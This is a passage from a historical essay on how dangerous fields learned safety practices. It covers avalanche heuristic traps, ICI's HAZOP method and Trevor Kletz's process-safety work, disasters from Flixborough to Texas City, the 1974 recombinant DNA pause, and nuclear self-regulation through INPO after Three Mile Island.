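The American committee accepted this in 1948. It allowed for "a certain legitimate risk" if climbers calculated it and kept it small. It opposed outright restrictions on climbing and preferred "persuasive but friendly advice". In its thirty-fifth annual report, the committee still held individuals responsible for finding out about avalanche danger. So the sport deliberately does mostly without outside checks on behaviour.

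However, consent to the risks of climbing has limits. Croz and the Taugwalders were on the Matterhorn because it was their job, and Hadow's slip killed three other people. People also can't accept a risk they don't know about. The committee members who trusted plaited rope before 1864 had never agreed to climb on rope that would break in a five-foot fall.

A fairer test for a voluntary field is whether people take roughly the risk they think they are taking. The "new Alpinist" of 1931, who the *Alpine Journal* complained was out for "the maximum of danger", might do better on that test than a cautious skier who misreads a slope. Although the test is too lenient on anyone who endangers a partner or a rescuer, it distinguishes deliberate risk-taking from misjudgment.

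### Avalanche victims and obvious warnings

Ian McCammon, an American avalanche researcher, became interested in such errors after a friend named Steve died in an avalanche. Steve was an experienced skier with avalanche training. He had a four-year-old daughter and had said that his reckless days were over. He died on a popular route he had visited less than a week before. The avalanche danger was high that day, and his group had discussed it with another party ten minutes before the accident.

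McCammon (2004), in *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents*, reviewed 715 accidents in the United States between 1972 and 2003. For each accident, he counted how many of seven obvious warning signs were present, such as a known avalanche path, fresh snow, a posted hazard warning or another recent avalanche nearby. Almost three-quarters of the accidents had at least three.

Ignorance does not explain this well. Of the parties whose training McCammon could establish, 43% included someone with formal avalanche training, and trained parties had faced about as many warning signs as untrained ones. Highly trained parties did markedly worse on familiar ground, where they faced about the same hazard as people with little or no training.

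He proposed that people fall back on rules of thumb that serve them well elsewhere:

- Familiarity: a slope that was safe before must be safe now.
- Consistency: having chosen a goal, the group sticks to it.
- Acceptance: people take risks to impress others, especially men in mixed groups.
- The expert halo: the group trusts a confident leader who may know no more than anyone else.
- Social facilitation: skilled people take more risks when others are around.
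- Scarcity: untracked snow looks more attractive when someone else might get there first.

The familiarity trap is close to what Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. McCammon also suspected that some victims were using their training to ski in more dangerous conditions. If so, courses might let people go further without reducing the number who die, as the dynamic belay seems to have done for climbers.

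Avalanche courses widely adopted McCammon's six traps, with more confidence than his evidence justified. Johnson, Mannberg and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the heuristic traps paradigm in avalanche education*, point out that he studied only accidents. Nobody knows how many groups followed a confident leader past three warning signs and came home safely. Trained people may also be common among the victims because they ski more often. McCammon had warned that his data could show only correlations. His count of warning signs is more reliable. It shows that most victims had evidence of danger in front of them, although it can't show that the signs were good predictors.

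Johnson and colleagues also call avalanche terrain a "wicked learning environment", where experience teaches the wrong lessons. Skiers usually have a good day even after a bad decision. Those who cross a slope that almost slid will usually never know it, which is a serious problem for any plan to learn from near misses. Canada's Mountain Information Network collects the cases that people do notice, including near misses and avalanches that skiers set off, according to the UIAA's *Accident Data Reporting*.

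### Recent figures

Johnson and colleagues estimate that avalanches kill about 250 people a year in the world's alpine countries, and think the accident rate has probably fallen in recent decades as more people have taken up winter sports in the mountains. Austria has unusually complete records of all kinds of mountain accidents. Its alpine police log more than 8,000 a year, including every death, according to the UIAA.

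The American Alpine Club's 2025 report drew on 210 accidents from the previous year, according to Outdoor Sportswire's *9 Interesting Stats From 210 Climbing Accidents Last Year* (2025). The total isn't comparable with the 23 of 1953, because the club now picks the most instructive cases and far more people climb. For the same edition, the researcher Valerie Karr reviewed 20 years of these reports and found patterns including risk normalisation and what the American Alpine Club's *2025 Climbing Accident Trends* calls "the mentor trap". Both sound much like items on McCammon's list.

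One American club, the Mountaineers, does publish rates. Its *Climbing Incidents by Category Through 4Q 2025* shows that incidents rose from 31 in 2021 to 45 in 2025. The club writes up even minor ones, such as a twisted ankle and a climbing shoe dropped down a cliff. There were 17 slips and falls in each year, but their rate dropped from 6.6 to 4.2, which implies that members climbed over 50% more in 2025. On that basis, the rate for all incidents fell by less than 10%.

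## Chemical plants, 1963 to today: a method that came before the disasters and a discipline that came after

Chemical engineers create most of the hazards in a plant, so they can look for them on the drawings before construction starts. In the early 1960s, engineers at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) developed a systematic way of doing this, the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases in industrial plants, became a discipline only later, after a series of fatal accidents.

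People had died in the chemical industry long before HAZOP. Nobel Explosives, one of the companies that merged to form ICI in 1926, brought long experience of making black powder and, like du Pont's early mills, of keeping explosives at a safe distance, according to *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, a history from the Institution of Chemical Engineers. ICI's experience can therefore show only whether engineers needed new deaths to invent precautions for a new generation of plants, and whether they needed such deaths to take those precautions seriously.

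### The phenol plant study

Ken Gee, a production manager at ICI, wanted to check the design of a new plant for making phenol, an ingredient of plastics. He borrowed critical examination, a technique ICI used to question management decisions by asking what the alternatives were. According to *Safety first* (2016) in C&I, the magazine of the Society of Chemical Industry, three people worked on the study three days a week for four months, or about 50 days. During the study they switched from asking what else the plant could do to asking how it could depart from what its designers intended.

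Flavell-While, in *Trevor Kletz*, reports that the study found many hazards and operating problems that nobody would otherwise have foreseen. Sources differ by a year on when it took place. TU Delft, the Dutch technical university, dates HAZOP to 1963, while Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, puts its beginnings in 1964. Both dates are before the fatal fires that changed ICI's approach to safety.

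### One pipe and four guidewords

A modern HAZOP team usually has five to eight people, including the engineers who designed the plant and someone who will run it. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommends an independent chair. The team picks one pipe on the drawings, and the designer explains what it is for and how it should behave. The chair then goes through a list of guidewords, each describing a way the flow could differ from the plan.

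Suppose a pump sends a flammable liquid from a storage tank, through a control valve, into a reactor, where it reacts with a second chemical and gives off heat. The table shows what a team might write down. The causes come from a list by Hydro Tasmania (2026), an Australian electricity company, and the rest is illustrative.

| Guideword | Possible cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | The storage tank is empty | The pump runs dry and overheats, and the reaction stops | Fit a low-level alarm that also stops the pump |
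| More flow | The control valve fails open | The reaction gives off heat faster than the cooling system can remove it | Fit a second valve that closes if the reactor gets too hot |
| Less flow | The pipe leaks | Flammable liquid collects under the pipe and may catch fire | Fit a gas detector, and a valve at the tank that operators can close from a distance |
| Reverse flow | The reaction pushes the reactor's pressure above the pump's | The second chemical flows back into the storage tank and reacts there | Fit a non-return valve, and a shut-off valve that closes if the pump's pressure falls too low |

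Reverse flow best shows the method's value. A designer working out how to get liquid from a tank into a reactor has little reason to imagine the reactor's contents flowing back into the tank, which holds far more liquid and may have no cooling.

For each deviation, the team asks whether it could happen, whether it would matter and whether an operator would notice. If the existing safeguards are too weak, the team assigns the problem to someone and moves on, because the meeting is for finding problems rather than solving them. The NSW Department of Planning wants at least one member to have the authority to approve expensive changes. It also wants the minutes to record safeguards that the team found adequate, so that nobody later removes one without knowing what it was for.

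Studying a medium-sized plant takes a lot of time. It has about 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, and covering them takes around 40 meetings.

### Start-up failures as a motive

ICI had a commercial reason to spend that time. It was building much larger plants in the early 1960s, and some of them worked badly. Crawley recalls that one para-xylene plant took about three years to reach full capacity. A vinyl acetate plant was such a failure that ICI abandoned it in 1967 or 1968, within six months of starting it up.

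The phenol study happened several years before the vinyl acetate plant, so the plant can't have prompted it, but the plant did add to the pressure to turn a one-off exercise into a standard method. ICI first tried the fully developed version in 1968, on the boilers of a new olefins plant, under Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell. By then people had also died in fires at ICI, so it is less clear that the finished method came before the deaths than that the original study did.

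Later experience suggests that HAZOP could pay for itself. In 1977 ICI's Australian subsidiary bought a design for a polypropylene plant and spent about a year on a HAZOP. The plant started without process problems, and its first product met the specification. An American company bought the same design at the same time but decided against a HAZOP. According to IChemE, its plant started up 18 months late and had great difficulty making a saleable product. The comparison covers only two plants and relies on the memories of former ICI staff, and the American company may have had other troubles. But it shows why an engineer with no particular interest in safety might want a HAZOP.

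The start-up failures cost ICI a great deal of money, but the company could alter a plant, or write it off, and build the next one differently. Such failures and one manager's curiosity seem to have been enough to produce the technique, but the failures didn't persuade ICI to put an engineer in charge of safety.

### The fires of 1965 to 1967

At the time, ICI left safety to "elderly foremen, retired army officers and graduates in non-technical subjects", in the words of Trevor Kletz, a chemist who had spent 16 years in production. Kletz had been a part-time safety officer in 1955. The job was mostly ordering protective clothing and removing obvious mechanical hazards, and he found it dull.

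His division, Heavy Organic Chemicals, then had fatal fires in 1965, 1966 and 1967. Five people died in three years at its North Tees works alone. Gee, who had become production director, persuaded the board that safety needed someone with a technical background. Kletz became the division's technical safety adviser on 1 January 1968.

In *How We Changed the Safety Culture*, Kletz (2006) explains why the company took so long to see a pattern. Its lost-time accident rate, which mostly counted slips, falls and injuries from hand tools, was good. Each major division treated its first fire or explosion as an isolated event and fixed the immediate technical cause. The second raised a few doubts, but people accepted that something was fundamentally wrong only after the third. Kletz thought the main cause was probably the new plants, which were larger and hotter than the old ones, so leaks did more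 damage.

Many of the accidents of the 1960s also closely resembled others from ten or more years before. Kletz used to tell colleagues who had just had an accident not to bother writing a report, because he already had it on file. ICI had investigated the earlier accidents, written reports and made changes, but it then filed the reports, and within a decade most of the people who remembered the accidents had moved on.

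### What Kletz changed

Kletz never had more than eight people on his team, including secretaries. He began by estimating how likely each hazardous job was to kill the person doing it, and concentrated on the most dangerous ones. This only worked if he knew what the hazards were, so he encouraged HAZOP studies to find them. Bert Lawley, an expert in leading these studies, joined his group.

He also recruited two auditors, who examined a few important things thoroughly. They watched workers test every alarm and automatic shutdown, and compared the precautions on work permits with what people were actually doing. Soon after Kletz took the job, a blocked vent caused a vessel to burst, killing two men. ICI had a good system for testing relief valves, but the system did not cover open vents, which do the same job.

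Almost every week, Kletz gathered 12 to 20 managers and engineers to discuss an accident. He described what had happened and answered questions truthfully but, as in a real investigation, gave further details only when asked. The group then decided what should change. An hour's discussion conveyed no more information than ten minutes of reading, but Kletz believed people remembered it better and felt committed to recommendations they had made themselves.

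Kletz's monthly newsletter went to about 30 colleagues in 1968 and to several thousand readers by 1982, many of them at other companies. It covered near misses as well as accidents. In *Safety Newsletter Introduction*, he says that people let him describe their mistakes because he didn't say where they had happened. If anyone asked, he apologised for his poor memory. ICI had a moral reason for sharing and also a selfish one, since it spent a lot on safety and hoped its competitors would feel obliged to spend as much.

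Some of Kletz's innovations gradually lapsed after he retired, and the newsletter closed when his successor retired. Kletz blamed the freedom that had let him start things without asking permission, because it also let other people stop them.

### Why ICI's death rate fell

ICI measured deaths per 100 million working hours, which is roughly the number of deaths expected among 1,000 people over their whole working lives. ICI's rate fell from 7 in 1968 to 2.5 in 1982, according to Flavell-While. On the same scale, DuPont's rate in 1931 was 9.

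Process accidents such as fires, explosions and toxic leaks account for most of the fall. Their rate rose from about 1.4 to 4 during the 1960s, then dropped to about 0.2 by the end of the 1970s. The rate for all other accidents fell much less, from about 3 to a little over 2. This pattern fits Kletz's focus on process hazards, since he left hard hats and safety shoes to the older safety officers.

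The decline is unlikely to be due to chance. ICI employed about 120,000 people in Britain in the 1970s. If each worked 2,000 hours a year, a rate of 4 means nearly ten process deaths a year, and a rate of 0.2 means one every two years. The figures are five-year averages, which reduces the effect of a single bad year. Some decline was likely anyway after such a bad decade, but the rate ended far below its 1960 level.

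It is harder to say how much credit Kletz deserves. His formal responsibility covered a division of about 10,000 people, a twelfth of ICI's British workforce, so other divisions must have improved too. Some copied his methods. Others had their own specialists, including a group in Manchester that studied runaway reactions, in which a chemical mixture heats itself faster than the plant can cool it. Amyotte (2019), in *What Went Right*, notes that Kletz readily credited other people's work.

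Engineers may also have got better at running the larger plants as they gained experience with them. Parliament passed a new health and safety act in 1974, and the disaster at Flixborough that year frightened the whole industry. Knowing exactly when the improvement began would help to separate these explanations, but the published figures are averages and don't show it. I think a technical safety programme probably caused a good part of the fall, given how much process deaths fell compared with other deaths, but the figures don't show how large a part.

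### DuPont after the Louisville explosion

DuPont had a similar experience. In 1965 an explosion at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, killed 12 people, injured 61 and did more than $50 million of damage. The company had run formal safety commissions since 1911 and had greatly reduced its injury rate, but Klein dates its modern process safety programme to this explosion.

Managers asked every site to look for ways its processes could cause a catastrophe. They also introduced an annual review to check that changes to a plant had not created new hazards. Guidance on reviewing hazards followed in 1973, and a comprehensive company guideline in 1979, 14 years after the explosion. DuPont and ICI both had long experience of preventing everyday injuries, but neither treated process hazards as a separate problem until people had died in its own plants.

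### Flixborough and the demand for HAZOP

On Saturday 1 June 1974, an explosion destroyed a chemical plant near Flixborough, in north Lincolnshire, that made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. It killed 28 of the 72 people on site and seriously injured 36. On a weekday, the main office would have been full. The plant's managers had removed a damaged reactor and installed a temporary pipe to bridge the gap, and that pipe may well have caused the disaster. Nobody senior on the site had expertise in mechanical engineering.

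A HAZOP of the original design would not have covered a pipe added later. To catch such additions, a company has to review each change before making it. Kletz says that ICI had already recognised the need for these reviews, but that Flixborough made it more urgent.

ICI had also begun to share HAZOP before the explosion. Lawley published a paper on the method in an American engineering journal in April 1974. Later that year, shortly after Flixborough, the Institution of Chemical Engineers offered the first course on it outside ICI, with ICI tutors. The course was fully booked, as were those of the next few years. The timing suggests that the disaster created much of the demand, but there had been no earlier course to compare it with, and some engineers might have signed up anyway. The industry's trade association published a guide in 1977, and by 1983 British chemical engineering degrees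 were expected to include the method.

As the method spread, some teams used it badly. Crawley describes study chairs in the 1980s who had only a few days' experience and read out guidewords in a staccato voice, and teams that never finished writing up their studies or following up the actions. On Hudson's ladder, this is calculative behaviour, in which the company has the procedure but nobody checks whether it works.

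A good study could still find hazards that mattered decades later. In 1984 a HAZOP of drilling on the Clyde oil platform found that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a degasser, a vessel that separates gas from drilling mud. The designers made the seal deeper. In 2010 gas blew out the seal of an off-the-shelf degasser on the Deepwater Horizon rig and spread into the drilling area. Eleven people died in the disaster. Crawley thinks applying the Clyde findings there could have reduced the damage.

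### "What you don't have, can't leak"

Kletz thought the official inquiry into Flixborough had missed its most important lesson. The explosion was so large because the plant held several hundred tonnes of flammable material. It held that much partly because only 6% of the raw material reacted on each pass through the reactors, and the rest had to be recovered and sent round again. A more efficient reaction would have needed far less material in the plant, leaving less to explode.

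He published the argument in 1978 as *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*. The idea, which he called inherent safety, is to remove a hazard instead of adding equipment to control it. He later set out four ways to do this:

- Intensification: keep less of the dangerous material.
- Substitution: use something less dangerous.
- Attenuation: use the material in a safer form or under milder conditions.
- Limitation of effects: change the design so that a failure does less harm.

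This differs from most precautions that come out of a HAZOP. A second valve can stick, or a company short of money can neglect it, but a tank that was never built needs no maintenance. Kletz found that engineers accepted this kind of precaution much more slowly than they accepted HAZOP, perhaps because they have to reconsider the process itself at a stage when they would rather get on with the details.

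### Bhopal, 1984

Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, stored methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make its pesticides. In December 1984 water got into the chemical and started a reaction that produced heat and pressure, and a cloud of methyl isocyanate escaped over the city. More than 2,000 people died within hours. Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues (2017), in *Safety management systems from Three Mile Island to Piper Alpha*, report that the count of direct deaths had tripled a decade later, and that officials listed 30,000 people as permanently injured.

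Union Carbide has consistently blamed sabotage. Even if that were true, the amount in storage would help explain why so many people died. Methyl isocyanate was an intermediate, a chemical the plant made only to turn it into something else, so storing it was convenient but not essential. Kletz's article had been in print for six years, but he doubted that the people concerned at Union Carbide had ever heard of it.

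Other companies moved quickly once they had seen the consequences. DuPont used methyl isocyanate to make an insecticide, and its researchers developed a process that produced the chemical inside the reactor and used it up immediately. ICI's Australian subsidiary held 10,000 litres of the chemical. It suspended processing, carried out a full HAZOP and had safely converted the whole stock into product by 1986.

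The Australian stock counts against the explanation that Union Carbide was simply ignorant. ICI had published the idea of inherent safety and made it part of its procedure for new projects, yet one of its own subsidiaries still held a large quantity of the same chemical. Knowing the principle had changed what ICI built, but it took the deaths at Bhopal to make ICI Australia start reviewing older plants, which its engineers had built before they had HAZOP.

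Bhopal also led to new institutions. In 1985 the American Institute of Chemical Engineers set up the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which publishes guidance for the industry. Regulation took longer. In October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips Petroleum plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people, including Mary Kay O'Connor, an operations superintendent whose name a university process safety centre now bears. Congress called for a process safety rule in 1990, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued one in 1992, almost 30 years after the phenol study. The rule requires companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse their process hazards, and it accepts HAZOP as one method.

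### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped from a vent stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers close to the unit.

The refinery's injury figures had been improving. A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken better personal injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe. ICI had made the same mistake in the 1960s, and Kletz had been writing about it for decades.

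The mistake is easy to make because serious process accidents are rare at any one site. At the worst rate ICI recorded, a plant with 1,000 workers who each work 2,000 hours a year would average one process death every 12 or 13 years. Since one explosion can kill several people, the gaps between fatal accidents would usually be even longer. A manager could spend a whole posting at a very dangerous plant and see no process deaths, while minor injuries such as sprained ankles fell every year. Counting leaks and failed alarms would give much earlier warning.

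Kletz also wrote that ICI in the 1960s might have looked for culprits among the workforce, as BP did after Texas City, but that by the mid-1970s it was looking for weaknesses in its management. He suggested testing a company by telephoning head office to report a fire. If the first question is about when production will resume, rather than about injuries, he wrote that the company needs better directors.

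### Recent findings of the US Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety Board, which began work in 1998, investigates chemical accidents and publishes its findings, but it can't fine companies or make rules. Amyotte counts the board's survival among the field's successes, since it had recently faced threats to its funding.

One of its investigations concerned a 2008 vessel explosion that killed two workers at a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia, which Union Carbide had once owned. Fragments hit a steel mesh shield around a tank of methyl isocyanate, and the tank was undamaged. Amyotte rightly cites the shield as a safety device that worked. But the explosion was also a near miss, because the plant was still storing the chemical that had devastated Bhopal 24 years earlier.

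Recent accidents have had similar causes to earlier ones. In September 2022 a fire killed two brothers who worked at a BP refinery near Toledo, Ohio, after flammable liquid overflowed from a tower, as it had at Texas City. The board's 2024 report criticised the refinery's protection against overflows, the flood of alarms its operators faced and its failure to learn from earlier incidents. In October 2024 two workers died at a PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, when hydrogen sulphide escaped during maintenance. The board found that workers had opened the wrong pipe. ICI's 1967 fire, the worst of the three that led to Kletz's appointment, had also happened because people neglected the procedures for preparing equipment for maintenance.

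## Genetic engineering and nuclear power, 1974 to today: collective action without a fatal accident

Two other fields acted sooner than the chemical companies. In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to postpone some experiments before any such experiment had hurt anyone. American nuclear operators began inspecting one another after a 1979 accident that killed nobody. However, both fields borrowed safety practices from people who had learned from deaths in microbiology laboratories and the nuclear navy.

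### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, began a project on SV40, a virus that can cause tumours. She proposed joining its DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and putting the combined DNA into bacteria. Her proposal alarmed other biologists from the summer of 1971 (Yi 2025).

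One of them, Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg put off further experiments because he could not be sure he and his staff were safe. He also knew that many people now handling viruses were biochemists, who thought of them as chemical reagents and lacked microbiologists' safety habits. In January 1973 he held a meeting on laboratory hazards at the Asilomar conference centre in California.

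By that summer Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* working genes for resistance to an antibiotic. Biologists at another conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

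- giving bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or for making toxins;
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

The 11 people who signed the letter acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Five of them had made recombinant molecules themselves, so they were delaying their own work. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the pause, which lasted about seven months.

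### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

In February 1975 about 150 scientists returned to Asilomar to decide whether to end the pause. Several lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. Most of the scientists agreed that research should resume if each experiment's containment matched its estimated risk. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) proposed four levels of containment, which the table summarizes.

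| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes, if the result is unlikely to be more harmful | No sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates fine droplets |
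| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure low enough that air flows into the room, weakened bacteria |
| High | Making an organism that could seriously endanger people or the environment | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all waste, weakened bacteria that have passed rigorous tests |

They wanted scientists to postpone a few experiments altogether, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

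Using weakened bacteria was perhaps the best idea to come out of the meeting. Biologists could breed strains that could not live outside a laboratory, so a spill would matter much less. This approach resembles what Trevor Kletz later called inherent safety. Berg and his colleagues still insisted that researchers test these strains before trusting them.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into formal guidelines. NIH (1976) announced on 23 June that the guidelines would apply from that day to its own laboratories and to everyone it funded. According to the notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, they were stricter than the recommendations.

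The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant using the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. For EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to feed the bacteria to animals to confirm they were safe.

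Other federal agencies later required the researchers they funded to follow the same rules, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Privately funded laboratories did not have to.

### Why the scientists agreed

Agreement was unusually easy to reach. Only a few groups had the technique in 1974, and several of their leaders had signed the letter. NIH paid for the vast majority of the research, so it could enforce the rules by withholding money. Scientists also had reason to think that politicians would write the rules if scientists did not. Federal, state and local legislators proposed controls during the 1970s, but Congress never passed any.

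Berg and his staff would also have been among the first to catch anything dangerous they made. The du Ponts ran a similar risk by living beside their powder mills, although the biologists feared that an infection could spread far beyond the laboratory.

Genetic engineers didn't need deaths in their own field to learn caution, because they could borrow most of their precautions from microbiology. Experiments at the high-risk level used facilities that microbiologists had designed for highly infectious agents. Microbiologists had become so careful partly because laboratory infections had killed their colleagues. In 1967, for example, laboratory workers in Germany and Yugoslavia caught the previously unknown Marburg virus from imported monkeys or their tissues, and seven people died.

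Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, so there is little evidence that stopping work saved lives. Asilomar is still good evidence that scientists can stop work over a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone. Stopping was fairly easy, though, because the pause was short and the technique had no practical applications yet, so nobody had to withdraw a profitable product.

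### What the meeting left out

Asilomar's organisers focused on accidental infection and ecological damage. Their statement does not discuss biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes, and it leaves large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture for later. Critics, including the Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff, have objected that the scientists defined the risks too narrowly and left the public out of the decision.

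The criticism seems fair, although a wider agenda would have made agreement within four days much less likely. Most of the people who chose the questions wanted to do the research, and they chose questions that biologists could answer with better laboratories and weaker bacteria. The programme for the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 included biological weapons and organisms intended for use outside conventional containment.

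### The accident at Three Mile Island

Nuclear engineers also took precautions before any commercial reactor had killed a member of the public. They put American power reactors inside containment buildings, gas-tight shells meant to contain radioactive material if the core failed. But in January 1961 a worker at SL-1, a small experimental army reactor in Idaho, pulled a control rod out too far, and the resulting steam explosion killed three men.

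Three Mile Island is a power station in Pennsylvania. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes what happened to its second reactor on 28 March 1979:

1. At about 4 a.m. the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped, so the generators could no longer remove heat from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but radioactive decay in the fuel continued to produce heat.
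2. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have. It then stuck open, although instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed.
3. Cooling water escaped through the valve as steam. No instrument measured the water level around the core, so the operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a separate tank that controls pressure. That level was high, and they assumed that water covered the core.
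4. To avoid filling the pressurizer completely, they cut back the emergency water. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate.
5. The water level fell, and part of the core melted.

The two million people living around the plant received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and the regulator found no detectable health effects. The reactor never ran again, and Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, classes the accident as a near miss and puts its cost at $973 million.

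The industry had already had warnings from less serious incidents. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. A government inspector raised concerns, and his superiors told him to stick to his own job. After a similar incident at another plant the following year, the manufacturer sent a memo to every owner of its reactors except the one that owned Three Mile Island. NIRS has an obvious interest in showing that the industry was careless, but if its account is right, operators had near misses to learn from and no reliable way to tell each other about them.

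### An industry that inspects itself

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. The commission's *Attitudes and Practices* concluded that the fundamental problems concerned people, not equipment. The commission began its recommendations, in *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, by telling the industry to "dramatically change its attitudes toward safety and regulations". It argued that following government rules did not guarantee safety, so operators should also set and enforce their own standards.

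The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this, and evidently recognized the problem before the commission reported. The commission's Kemeny report of October 1979 already mentions the "recently created" institute, although most accounts place INPO's founding after the report. *Changing Business as Usual*, from the Oil Spill Commission's inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon disaster, dates it to December. Pigford, a member of the Kemeny commission, thought that the shock and cost of the accident had moved the industry to act, as he wrote in *Supplemental View*.

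The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island changed how nuclear companies saw their competitors. Before then, officials recalled, each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". The accident showed that a failure at one plant could turn the public against all of them and lead regulators to close plants whose owners had done nothing wrong. Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Even a careful operator now had a strong financial reason to find out how carefully the others were working.

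INPO also drew on the nuclear navy. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of USS *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine. In 1963, the navy lost USS *Thresher*, with 129 people aboard, after a failed pipe joint rather than a reactor fault flooded the engine room. Within two months, the navy had overhauled its submarine safety system to check design, materials and maintenance much more strictly.

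### Inspections, grades and insurance

By 2010 an INPO inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection alone. Teams visited each site every two years for two weeks, watching people work and testing operators in a simulator. Inspectors from the industry could take good ideas back to their own plants. INPO also shared useful lessons with every operator, without naming the plant they came from.

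INPO grades each plant from 1 to 5. It first gave chief executives a comparison of their plants at a workshop in 1983, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). At INPO's annual conference, its president takes the chief executives into a private room and reveals every site's grade. Anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot, and a 5 leads to a shutdown. At dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.

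A poor grade also costs money, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges lower premiums for plants with top grades. The insurer requires owners to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. By 2010, no owner had ever left INPO.

INPO established its authority at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them, and the NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. A panel assembled by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several executives lost their jobs in 1988. The episode shows that other operators were willing to put real pressure on one of their own, but the process took more than three years and the government held the power to close the plant.

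The Oil Spill Commission concluded that self-policing can supplement regulation but not replace it. It cited the large American investment banks, which regulators began allowing to assess their own risks in 2004. The regulators' chairman ended that programme as a failure in 2008.

### Plant performance since the early 1980s

INPO published the following comparison in 2007:

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
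|---|---|---|
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | Above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant each year | 6 | None at most plants |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | High | Lower by a factor of 7 |
| Rate of industrial accidents | High | Lower by a factor of 7 |

The increase in the first measure, the capacity factor, means a typical plant was producing about 44% more electricity from the same equipment. Capacity factor measures reliability, not the chance of a meltdown. The fall in emergency shutdowns is better evidence of safety, because each shutdown means something went wrong and safety systems had to operate.

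Not all of the improvement can be attributed to INPO. The average capacity factor was about 50% in the early 1970s, 70% in 1991 and over 90% from 2002, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, so it had begun to rise before INPO existed. The NRC also became stricter after the accident, improved operators' training and placed at least two of its inspectors at every plant. Every American operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

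Operators also had a commercial reason to improve. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to INPO executive Jeff Place in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Camacho also cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and credited it with reducing unexpected shutdowns. I think INPO probably made a substantial difference, mainly because it gave operators a way to learn from one another that they had lacked in 1977. However, we can't use these figures to separate its effect from the NRC's.

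Performance has stayed high. INPO's contribution to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* says injuries and radiation doses were near record lows at the end of 2024. It also reports that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two record-low years, and that the industry was struggling to halve serious equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level. The NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

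### Davis-Besse in 2002, and the newcomers

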